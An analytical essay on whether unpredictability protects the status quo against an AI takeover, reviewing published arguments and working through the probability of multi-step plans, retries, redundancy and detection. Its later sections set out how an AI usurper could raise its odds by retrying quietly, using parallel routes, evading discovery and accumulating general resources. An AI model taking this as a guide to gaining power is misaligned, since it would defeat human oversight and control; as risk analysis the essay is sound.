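# Does environmental noise favor defenders of the status quo over usurpers?

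## The argument and its premises

In an AI takeover, an AI system or group of systems gains control of the world against the will of the people who now control it. Many writers on AI risk treat a sudden takeover as a serious possibility. Some critics reply that the world is too unpredictable for that. They argue that anyone who wants to seize power has to succeed at a long series of uncertain steps, while those who already hold power need only keep existing arrangements going, so bad luck should mostly hurt the challenger. The same reasoning can be applied to human challengers. Machiavelli wrote much the same about conspirators, and Clausewitz about attacking armies.

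The status quo here means the existing distribution of control, together with the institutions and infrastructure that maintain it. A defender is anyone who gets what they want if the status quo continues, including people who never think about defending anything. A usurper is a human or AI agent that tries to take control from those who hold it.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the kind of takeover story the critics have in mind. Someone keeps an advanced AI in a box and talks to it. A remark by the AI leads that person to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could understand and that ends in nanofactories able to kill everyone. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, the page's main authors, think chaos theory makes such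 a story ridiculous, because the AI would have to foresee every link, and somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something that no intelligence can predict.

This story is an easy target, as Heninger and Johnson more or less admit. They found no written version of it and rely on "oral tradition", and they say few people's views on AI risk depend on it. Written scenarios look different. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. An AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny first factory, which builds better machinery, which builds artificial bacteria that spread through the atmosphere and into people's bloodstreams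 and strike on a timer. The plan has perhaps half a dozen steps, and none of them requires the AI to predict one particular person's mood. It needs to know only that somebody will agree to mix the proteins, not who. Noise could defeat a plan like this only by making individual steps fail.

### The argument, step by step

The parts of the argument are scattered across essays, forum posts and comment threads, and its supporters rarely state more than two or three of them together. The full argument is as follows.

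1. To take control, a usurper has to complete many steps.
2. Noise can upset any of these steps, however capable the usurper.
3. A single failed step can end the whole attempt.
4. Defenders win by default: if nothing changes, they already have what they want.
5. Therefore, the more noise there is, the fewer takeovers succeed.

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* makes the fullest case that a takeover would require many steps. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to do new science, turn it into weapons, and recruit people to do the physical work. Thinking alone cannot supply what these steps need, including precision factories, raw materials, laboratory tests on living organisms, and know-how that people acquire only by doing the job. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and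 fit out. An AI that worked through a human front man would depend on that person for its followers' loyalty, and governments could freeze its money. These examples are better evidence that a takeover would be slow than that it would fail, since the F-35 did get built. Slowness matters to the argument because it leaves more time for something to go wrong.

One can also doubt that a usurper needs to *take* anything. The title of *Takeover Not Required*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on AI "takeover" of critical infrastructure, points to this doubt. If people voluntarily hand the power grid and the payment system to AI systems, much of the chain no longer applies.

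The clearest source for the premise that every plan runs into uncertainty is *The bullseye framework* (titotal, 2023), a forum essay by a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal counts four or five "wildly difficult" steps in Yudkowsky's scenario and believes that all plans for world domination will contain steps the essay calls incomputable. Some steps are incomputable because the calculation is too large. Solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for even a few atoms needs more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Others are incomputable because the planner lacks information, as when guessing a stranger's password on the first attempt from a chat log. The proteins are the weak point in Yudkowsky's scenario, because titotal doubts anyone could model them well enough to get a nanofactory without extensive trial and error.

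Strictly, this is ignorance more than noise, and experiments can remedy it, as titotal points out. But experiments take time, leave room for bad luck, and may be noticed by other people. This leads to the premise that one failure can end the attempt. Until an AI openly rebels, its developers can inspect and delete it without losing anything. If it rebels and loses, titotal expects the defeat to serve as a "warning shot". People would learn which plan it tried, monitor AI systems more closely and spend more on safety, so the next attempt would start from a worse position. Machiavelli made a similar observation about human plotters in *Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of his *Discourses* (available from Standard Ebooks). He wrote that conspiracies face difficulties and dangers at every stage, so many people plan them but few succeed.

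The same premise can count against the defenders. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the loss of a Mars probe that flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it should have entered orbit, probably because a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours into the feed lines. Such failures happen when people do something for the first time and cannot go back to repair it. The essay warns that humanity's first try at superintelligence (ASI) may be just as hard to repair. Whoever has only one try should fear noise, and it is not obvious that this is always the usurper.

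The oldest premise is that defenders win by default. In a chapter of *On War* (1832), available as HackerNoon's *Offence and Defence*, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote, "To preserve is easier than to acquire", because unused time counts in favour of the defence. Whenever the attacker pauses, out of fear, laziness or a mistake, the defender gains without doing anything. But Clausewitz assumed that both sides had equal means, a condition that tends to be missing from the AI version of the argument. He also saw defence as active, and in the same passage called it a shield made of well-aimed blows.

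Some writers on AI reject the premise. In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Thiessen considers an AI that guards a house against other AIs. He argues that it cannot just wait, because an attacker might cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. To do the job properly, it would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house itself. If Thiessen is right, defence against a capable enough attacker also requires many things to go well.

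None of these writers states the conclusion in the general form given above. titotal comes closest, claiming that delay, mistakes and detection together greatly lower the odds of AI domination, especially if people are watching for it. AI Impacts concludes only that one kind of plan is absurd.

### Noise, and where it comes from

Noise is variation in events that neither side controls or can predict in time to use, such as an unexpected storm that cuts the power, a supplier shipping the wrong part, or a guard swapping shifts with a friend. If the usurper can forecast an event and the defender cannot, the event is an advantage for the usurper. A much better forecaster would therefore be able to exploit some of what people now call noise, so a supporter of the argument needs a reason to think that plenty of noise would remain.

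Chaos theory supplies one of the argument's premises. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define a chaotic system as one in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. The system's rules may determine its future completely, but even small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present soon grow large enough to make predictions useless. Some error is unavoidable because instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, outside forces affect the system, and heat and quantum effects disturb it at small scales.

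AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R, with gaps of at least L between them. Suppose the aim is off by a tiny distance d. The ball then strikes the curved edge at a point shifted by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle, and as the ball crosses the gap the doubled angle opens into a sideways error of at least 2Ld/R. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, and after N bounces

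error ≥ (2L/R)^N × d.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the factor is 5. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, more than the radius of a disk. The forecaster then cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

More precise measurement extends forecasts surprisingly little. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, uses an even simpler rule, which is to square the last number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. Two runs that start at 0.5 and 0.5 plus 10⁻¹⁰ stay close for about 44 steps and then diverge permanently. In another test, making the measurement a million times more precise moved the limit of useful forecasting only from 49 steps to 74. Those figures imply that the error grows about 1.7-fold per step, so forecasting each extra step requires about 1.7 times as much precision.

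Even so, the numbers in that example always stay between −2 and 2, and a forecaster can know this from a very crude measurement. Weather is similar. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of detailed forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place remain usable and do better than any simulation. No amount of intelligence will let a usurper predict rain on a given afternoon next month, but a plan that only needs a wet month at some point in the winter avoids this problem.

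It is also much harder to show that the systems a usurper would have to deal with are chaotic. AI Impacts thinks it likely that markets are chaotic to some extent and that some aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, but concedes that this is hard to prove for systems with so many variables. In a chaotic system, some noise remains however intelligent the predictor is, but how much of it would affect an attempt to take power is an open empirical question.

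### Three claims that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from sliding between these:

- Noise limits everyone's foresight.
- Noise limits the usurper more than the defender.
- Noise preserves the status quo.

Chaos theory supports only the claim that everyone's foresight is limited. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, considers the argument that chaos is common, that plans need predictions, and that a superintelligence can therefore plan only so far. It then replaces "superintelligence" with "humans". The reasoning works just as well, yet humans plan and carry out a great deal. Defenders also need to predict which of many odd signals is a real plot, which official will stay loyal, and which piece of equipment will break next. Noise that disrupts an attack may also keep defenders from detecting it.

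Limited foresight puts the usurper at a disadvantage only if there is some asymmetry between the two sides. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that the asymmetry could come from how often each side corrects the system. Somebody who understands a chaotic system very well can nudge it to produce a large effect later, but other agents who steer the same system and correct it more often can cancel the nudge with much less intelligence, provided it does not disable them first. This seems right, but it favours whoever observes and corrects most often, which may not be the defender. The commenter acknowledges that a usurper could plant a self-repairing process in the system that keeps correcting on its behalf.

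Even if noise does hurt usurpers more than defenders, it would not necessarily preserve the status quo, because the status quo can also break down in other ways. Suppose that in a calm decade there is a 4% chance that a usurper takes over and a 1% chance that the status quo breaks down in some other way. It then has a 95% chance of surviving. If in a noisy decade the usurper's chance falls to 1% but the chance of some other breakdown rises to 10%, the status quo's chance of surviving falls to 89%.

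The argument assumes that defenders win by default, but they do so only if nothing changes, and noise consists of things changing. The argument therefore works only in a world turbulent enough to ruin a usurper's plans but calm enough for existing institutions to continue without much effort. Such a world is possible if those institutions absorb shocks better than conspiracies do, but someone has to show that they do.

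### The end of the status quo and the victory of a usurper

In the invented example, the people in charge can lose control without a particular usurper gaining it. Noise can cause this, for instance through a run of failed harvests or a financial panic that leaves nobody in command. It can also happen during a failed takeover attempt. titotal argues that humanity would be hard to defeat because people can live and fight without the internet, computers or electricity. Suppose that is true, and an AI destroys all three and then loses. Humanity has survived, but most of the infrastructure that maintained the old distribution of control is gone, and the status quo is very likely gone too.

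The number of plotters also matters. Machiavelli observes that few conspiracies succeed, but in the same passage he remarks that many more princes have lost their lives and states through conspiracies than through open war. Both can be true because few people have the power to wage open war on a prince, whereas anyone can conspire. If a hundred independent plots each have a 2% chance of success, any given plotter will almost certainly fail, but the prince has about an 87% chance of falling.

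Premises 1 to 3 bear directly on a specific AI system's chances of winning, which is what someone who fears that system needs to know. Someone who wants existing institutions to last has to add up the chances of every way they could end, including those in which nobody wins.

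## How success falls as uncertain steps accumulate

Suppose a takeover plan has n steps and fails if any one of them fails, which makes it a conjunctive plan. Suppose also that each step succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one step has no bearing on the others. The usurper gets through step one in a fraction p of cases, and through step two in a fraction p of those, which makes p × p. Every further step multiplies the total by p again, so

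P(success) = p^n.

| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 0.0014% |

A usurper with a 95% chance of getting each step right is more likely than not to have failed by the fourteenth step. At 80% this happens by the fourth step, and at 99% not until the sixty-ninth.

A few hard steps can reduce the chance of success as much as many easy ones. Five steps with a 50% chance each will all succeed about 3% of the time, which is less often than fifty steps with a 95% chance each. So the four or five "wildly difficult" steps that titotal counted in Yudkowsky's scenario would make most attempts fail, if each step has at most a 50% chance of success and the AI gets only one try at each.

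The number of steps in a plan means little unless the size of a step is defined. Recruiting a laboratory technician could count as one step or as ten. A 20-step plan with a 95% chance of success at each step has a 36% chance overall. If someone splits every step in half but still gives each one a 95% chance, the plan's estimated chance drops to 13%, even though the plan is the same. Each half-step should have a chance of about 97.5%.

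### Steps that depend on one another

Real steps do affect one another, and the general rule allows for this. For steps A1 to An,

P(all succeed) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A1 and A2) × … × P(An | all earlier steps),

where the vertical bar means "given". This rule holds for any events whatever, and p^n is the special case in which every factor equals p.

Differences in ability between usurpers are enough to make p^n wrong when p is their average success rate per step. Suppose defenders face a usurper who is equally likely to be an able one, who succeeds at 99% of steps, or a weak one, who succeeds at 80%. Over 20 steps, the able usurper wins 81.8% of the time and the weak one 1.2%, so the overall chance is about 41%. If the defenders used the average rate of 89.5% per step, they would calculate 0.895^20, or about 11%, and underestimate the danger almost fourfold.

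The average of 89.5% is right for the first step but too low for later ones, because weak usurpers tend to drop out early, so one that has survived several steps is probably able. After five successes, the chance that the usurper is able has risen from 50% to 74%, and the chance that it passes the next step from 89.5% to 94%. After ten successes, these chances are 89% and 97%. By the twentieth step, they are 98% and almost 99%. Multiplying the chances of passing each of the twenty steps gives 41% again.

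The usurper in this example fails 58.5% of the time, mostly because it may be the weak kind. That possibility accounts for 49.4 percentage points, and the able kind's bad luck accounts for the other 9.1. Only those 9.1 points count toward the claim that noise stops usurpers *however capable they are*.

Dependence between steps can also hurt the usurper, since the victims of an early theft may tighten security before the next one. Suppose the first of twenty steps has a 95% chance of success and the chance drops by one percentage point with each later step, to 76% for the last. The whole plan then succeeds about 4% of the time, against 36% if every step stayed at 95%. Whether p^n overstates or understates the usurper's chances therefore depends on whether early successes mostly reveal an able usurper or mostly alert the defenders.

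### Chains of actions and chains of premises

People also multiply probabilities when they estimate whether an AI takeover will ever happen, but each factor is then an assessor's estimate that a premise of an argument is true, rather than the chance that the usurper completes a step of its plan. Noise can make those steps fail, but many of the premises concern matters in which the usurper plays no part.

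*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concerns AI systems that can plan, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith splits the risk from these systems into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

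| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
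| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers not to take these numbers too seriously. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Modest changes to six factors can double their product. For instance, raising the first five estimates to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and leaving the last unchanged gives just over 10%.

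Carlsmith's other 95% includes cases with no usurper, so the 5% is not a power-seeking AI's chance of success. He gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070. In other cases, nobody has much reason to build them, or they turn out to be safe enough. Only the fifth premise is about whether a bid for power fully succeeds, and he puts that chance at 40%, given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. More noise might well lower that 40%, but it has no obvious bearing on whether such systems are affordable or whether companies want them.

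### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who split a forecast into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities tend to get numbers far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes his three-part account.

- **Weak conditioning.** An estimate for a late stage should assume that every earlier stage went through. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. Yudkowsky's example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's first bid for the Republican nomination might collapse. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages with the opinion of Trump he held at the start, and not with the one he would have held after watching Trump win. Giving 89.5% to the twentieth step in the example above is the same mistake.
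- **Missing alternatives.** There may be several ways to reach a stage, so that some of the listed events do not have to happen.
- **Reluctance to give high probabilities.** Suppose an event needs ten stages and each is 99% likely given the ones before, so that the event is 90% likely. A cautious reader who never goes above 90% for anything will arrive at 35%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

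Carlsmith had similar worries about his own report. As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises instead of six, and 65% × 35% × 20% again came to about 5%. He also reworded the premises to describe things going well. He doubted that this removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepted that 5% was strictly a lower bound, since someone might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

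*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises an objection that rewording the premises does not answer. Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding a catastrophe. Eli would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's risk estimates. Eli likens this to a concern of Nate Soares, who thinks the risk may be more naturally disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On that view, humanity is the side that has to get many things right. Neither framing is a mistake, but the choice between them can determine which side seems to need luck.

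The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities for events that all have to happen still gives the correct answer. jefftk defends using the method in practice. He had used it in a post to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future people can revive someone whose body or brain was frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. jefftk replies that he did condition each estimate on the earlier ones, that he could see no serious alternative route to revival, and that he was not a motivated sceptic, because he would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. He admits that it is hard to condition strongly enough. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure.

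His best evidence comes from conversion funnels, the steps by which a visitor becomes a paying customer. He says people who estimate each step and multiply do much better than people who guess the overall rate. This is a fair point, but funnels are an easy case because a company can measure what share of the visitors who reached step three went on to step four, so each figure already takes the earlier steps into account. Nobody has figures like that for takeovers. Yudkowsky offers only two examples of the method failing, and jefftk says it would take many more to tell whether it helps or hurts in general. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, makes the stronger claim that the method gives systematically low answers, and states 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

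The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and won't put any of them below 10% will conclude that disaster is at least 65% likely. If each route actually has a 1% chance, the total is just under 10%. Using fewer premises doesn't reliably prevent these errors either, because, as Carlsmith warns, a short argument can hide how many things have to be true.

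### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

A recent exchange shows how much turns on the conditioning. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone. The reviewer disagreed and named five things that might prevent this, each with its chance of working if the earlier ones do not:

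- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training gives them acceptable goals (70%);
- more sophisticated methods give them acceptable goals (70%);
- people catch dangerous AI in time and shut it down (60%);
- the AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog says it would be insane to accept even this risk.

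The reviewer knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each estimate assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. The reviewer also argued that the case differed from Silver's, since a candidate who has survived three stages will very probably survive the rest, while an AI that turns out to have bad goals may still not kill everyone. The reviewer added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities at all.

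Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling an estimate conditional does not make it conditional. He accused the reviewer of all three parts of the fallacy. His most convincing evidence is about the two 70% figures. The reviewer expects more sophisticated methods to work partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. But that estimate applies only to worlds where a great deal of reinforcement learning has already failed, so the reviewer is counting the same reason for hope twice.

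Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The product stays the same, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but a reader who accepted 70% twice may hesitate to accept 91%. If the failure of ordinary training is evidence that every other method is less likely to work, and the second 70% should be 40%, the total doubles to 5.2%. If it is also evidence that people are less likely to catch a dangerous AI, and the 60% should be 30%, the total rises to about 9%.

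Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. Malicious people could use an obedient AI, a risk Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated at 8%. A single rogue system could do enormous harm even if most others behave safely. People could also lose control gradually as AIs outcompete them. He would keep just two stages: humanity might not build superintelligence, and things might be fine if it does.

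Harms then also multiplies stages. For people to catch a dangerous AI in time, he says, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice it, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, all five happen only about one time in three, far below the reviewer's 60%. His list is open to the same criticism as the reviewer's, since the five chances are probably not independent. For example, a public frightened enough to band together is also more likely to support a ban.

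A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that the case for doom requires many things to all happen, so the case against it requires only one of them not to happen. That is correct, but it does not make any particular safeguard likely to work, because a safeguard can also require several things to all happen, such as five people each doing their jobs.

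Another commenter pointed out that Harms had taken the term "RLHF" too literally, because the reviewer had used it as shorthand for present methods in general. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Harms conceded that, if so, much of his section on ordinary training might not hold up. The complaint about double counting still holds, and is if anything stronger, because the first 70% then covers more methods and leaves fewer untried ones for the second.

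Little of the disagreement is about whether a usurper could carry out a long plan. Bentham's Bulldog gives only a 20% chance that a superintelligence would be unable to win if nobody had stopped it, perhaps because it would need experiments it could not hide. Harms thinks that by then it would have money, helpers and access to laboratories. The low total comes mostly from the chance that no hostile superintelligence exists, or that people shut it down early.

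### What the arithmetic establishes for a fixed plan

When a usurper's plan has a fixed list of steps that must all succeed, noise does the most harm to long plans. If noise raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% per step, the chance of success falls from 97% to 86% for a 3-step plan, and from 61% to 8% for a 50-step plan. Usurpers therefore have good reason to prefer short plans, and evidence that some kind of takeover needs many steps is a reason to think it less likely.

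The size of the effect depends on how often steps fail even for a very able usurper. Noise alone reduces a 20-step plan's chance of success to one in ten only if each step has about an 11% chance of failing however well the usurper plans. At 1%, the plan still works about four times out of five. The formula does not give this failure rate, so it has to be measured or argued for step by step.

The formula applies to defenders as well as usurpers if they really do have to succeed every year. Harms gives an example in which humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century. Someone who feels that 99% is a reasonable guess for each year ends up with a 63% chance of doom. Harms offers the example as a warning against careless estimates, and the 99% may be a bad guess, but the multiplication is the same.

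The formula also applies only if any failed step ends the attempt and no step has a substitute. A usurper who can retry a failed step, or reach the same result another way, has better odds than p^n.

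## How retries, replanning and redundancy change the arithmetic

A boiler on a timer heats a house for the same three hours every morning, whatever the temperature indoors. If somebody leaves a window open, the boiler still shuts off on schedule and the house stays cold. A thermostat measures the temperature and keeps the boiler running until the room is warm. Control engineers call the timer open-loop control because it receives no information about the result, and the thermostat closed-loop control because it uses that information to correct the heating.

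The formula p^n describes a usurper who follows a fixed list of steps and tries each one once. Few people carry out important plans this way. When a supplier ships the wrong part, the buyer returns it and orders again, or finds another supplier. A usurper can also replan, which means choosing each step based on how the last one went.

Feedback helps only if it is accurate and the system can act on it. A thermostat won't warm a freezing room if its sensor reads 20 degrees or the boiler is broken. Usurpers are especially exposed to false readings because defenders can hide what they know. If investigators discover a plot and quietly keep watching it, the plotters will see nothing wrong and carry on.

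### What a failed try costs

Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p. If a try fails, there is a probability d that the failure is terminal and ends the whole attempt, for instance because a guard raises the alarm. Otherwise the usurper can try again with the same chance as before. Let q be the probability that the usurper eventually passes the step. It can succeed at once, with probability p. Or it can fail without serious consequences, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which puts it back where it started, with a chance q of passing. So

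q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q,

and solving for q gives

q = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If every failure is terminal, d is 1 and q is just p. If no failure is terminal, d is 0 and the usurper always gets through in the end, provided p is above zero and it has unlimited time. For a plan of 20 steps, the chance of completing all of them is q^20:

| Chance of success per try | Every failure is terminal | 1 in 10 is terminal | 1 in 100 is terminal |
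|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 15% | 82% |

With a 50% chance per try, retries raise the 20-step plan's chance of success from about one in a million to four in five, without making the steps fewer or easier. Halving the plan to 10 steps while keeping every failure terminal would raise the chance to only 0.1%. The share of failures that are terminal can therefore matter more than the number of steps. When that share is small, doubling it does about as much harm as doubling the length of the plan. A 40-step plan in which 5% of failures are terminal succeeds 14% of the time, almost as often as a 20-step plan in which 10% are terminal.

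Retries make a large difference in scenarios with a few very hard steps, like the one titotal criticised. If an AI gets one try at each of five steps, with a 10% chance of success at each, it will complete all five once in 100,000 attempts. If it can keep trying and only 1% of failures are terminal, it will complete them 65% of the time. titotal doubted that anyone could design the proteins for a nanofactory without extensive trial and error. A protein that folds the wrong way in a private laboratory wastes some materials and a few weeks, but unless somebody notices, the AI can try another.

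The formula assumes that a second try has the same chance as the first. That is reasonable when the failure was bad luck, such as a power cut from a storm that will probably be gone next week, but not when the step was never possible. Suppose each step has a one-in-ten chance of being impossible, and otherwise succeeds on 56% of tries. A first try still succeeds about half the time. But the usurper's chance of completing 20 steps, with 1% of failures terminal, falls from 82% to 10%, because retrying cannot get it past an impossible step.

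Retrying is a problem for the argument from noise, because noise causes the kind of failure that retrying fixes best. If takeovers fail mostly because some steps are beyond any AI, there is a stronger case that retrying won't help much, but that case is about ability and would apply just as well in a world with little noise.

### Parallel routes and shared causes

A usurper who cannot pass a step one way may be able to pass it another way. If there are k independent routes and each works with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

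P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each route has a 50% chance of working, a step with three routes succeeds 87.5% of the time, with five 97%, and with seven 99%. A 20-step plan with one route per step succeeds once in a million attempts. With three routes per step it succeeds 7% of the time, with five 53%, and with seven 85%. These figures assume that a failed route does no damage to the others.

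In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how redundancy can make a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. He started from a problem much like p^n. If each part has a small probability ε of giving the wrong output, errors accumulate along a chain of parts until the final output is no better than a coin toss.

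One of his remedies is to run three copies of a machine on the same input and feed their outputs to a part that goes with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting part can also fail, so the error after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When each copy is wrong 5% of the time and the voting part fails 0.5% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Voting again at every stage stops errors from piling up, provided the voting parts are reliable enough. If they fail more than one time in six, the accuracy of the result approaches 50% even with repeated votes.

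Voting in threes also takes a very large number of parts. Each extra stage in the chain triples the number, and von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 stages deep would need about 2 × 10^76. His other method, which needs fewer parts, sends each signal along a bundle of lines. The signal counts as a yes if at least 93% of the lines fire and as a no if at most 7% do. After each operation, additional parts push the share of firing lines back towards whichever extreme is nearer. If parts fail 0.5% of the time, increasing the bundle from 1,000 lines to 5,000 cuts the chance of a malfunction from about 3% to a few in a million.

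A long chain of unreliable steps can therefore be reliable overall. It is less clear how far this applies to a takeover, because a vote among a machine's components can catch a wrong signal before it has any effect, while an official who refuses a usurper's bribe has already heard the offer.

The calculations also assume that parts fail independently, which von Neumann knew to be unrealistic. Without that assumption, he could say only that a majority vote's error is at most ε + 3η. This bound is higher than the error of a single copy, so the vote may not help.

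One event or flaw that defeats several supposedly independent routes is a common-cause failure. Suppose a usurper needs to move money and sets up five front companies, each with a 50% chance of getting a payment through. If they are independent, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. Now suppose they all use the same payment network, and there is a 20% chance that the network blocks every one of them. If it does not, each company succeeds 62.5% of the time, so the chance for any single company is still 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The chance that at least one gets through is now

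0.8 × (1 − 0.375^5) ≈ 79%.

Even a hundred front companies could not raise this above 80%. If each of 20 steps has a separate shared weakness of this kind, the whole plan succeeds about 1% of the time, compared with 53% if the routes are independent. If a single weakness runs through all 20 steps, the usurper has to avoid it only once, and wins 69% of the time. That is better than 53% because, when the weakness does not strike, every route in the example works more than half the time. An AI that delegates to copies of itself has an obvious shared weakness, since whatever fools one copy will probably fool the others.

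Parallel routes also give defenders more chances to detect the plan. Suppose again that each route works half the time, and that each failed route has a 10% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that at least one route works and none exposes the plan is 50% with one route and 77% with four, but falls to 60% with ten. A usurper who tried the ten routes one at a time, stopping as soon as one worked, would complete the step 91% of the time. The main reason to run them in parallel is to save time.

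### Plans that need little prediction

A usurper needs resources to switch plans. Money, computing power, stolen passwords and loyal helpers are useful in many futures, so a usurper can collect them without knowing which future will arrive. Many writers on AI risk expect AI systems with very different goals to seek power for this reason, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

An invented example shows why noise does little to stop this. Suppose next year could bring any of ten equally likely situations. A plan made for one of them works 90% of the time in that situation and never in the others, so its overall chance of success is 9%. General resources might work only 40% of the time in each situation, but their overall chance is also 40%, and they require no forecast. If the world becomes less predictable and the number of equally likely situations rises to twenty, the plan's chance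 falls to 4.5% while that of the general resources stays at 40%.

Commenters in a forum discussion of AI takeover make a similar point with chess. Human players tend to settle on one or two lines of attack, whereas chess programs will switch to a completely different goal from one move to the next. An army needs a simple strategy that many people can coordinate around, such as invading northern France, but an AI with far more working memory might not. It could pursue a separate plan for taking over each country, and many of these plans would not interfere with one another. It could also hide data centres in a country it had already taken and use them against the rest.

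If there were 20 such plans, each with an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. But taking one country is far from controlling the world, and the plans would probably not be independent. If one government discovered a plot, every other government would start looking for one in its own country, and if the same AI was behind all the plots, what investigators learned from one would help them find the others. Another objection from the same discussion is that the first AI systems able to attempt any of this might be unusually bad planners for their level of ability. They would then gain less from pursuing many plans than a chess program does.

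### Time, traces and steps with only one try

With a 50% chance of success per try and few terminal failures, 20 steps take about 40 tries on average. The five very hard steps, at 10% each, take about 46. Each try takes time, during which defenders may discover the plot for reasons unrelated to any particular failure.

Suppose a failed try never ends the plot by itself, but each try takes a month, and defenders have a 2% chance each month of discovering the plot and ending it. With a 50% chance of success per try, the usurper completes all 20 steps 45% of the time. If a try takes only a week and the risk is 0.5% per week, this rises to 82%. A usurper who must wait for factories and laboratories therefore gains less from retries than one who mostly writes software. The long production times in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* matter more here than they did for a fixed plan, because they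 limit how many times a usurper can retry.

Some steps allow only one try. For example, nobody can secretly rehearse an open rebellion against the actual defenders. The 20-step plan with a 50% chance per try and 1% of failures terminal succeeded 82% of the time. If three of its steps allow only one try, it succeeds 11% of the time. The other seventeen steps together have an 84% chance of success, so nearly all the risk comes from those three.

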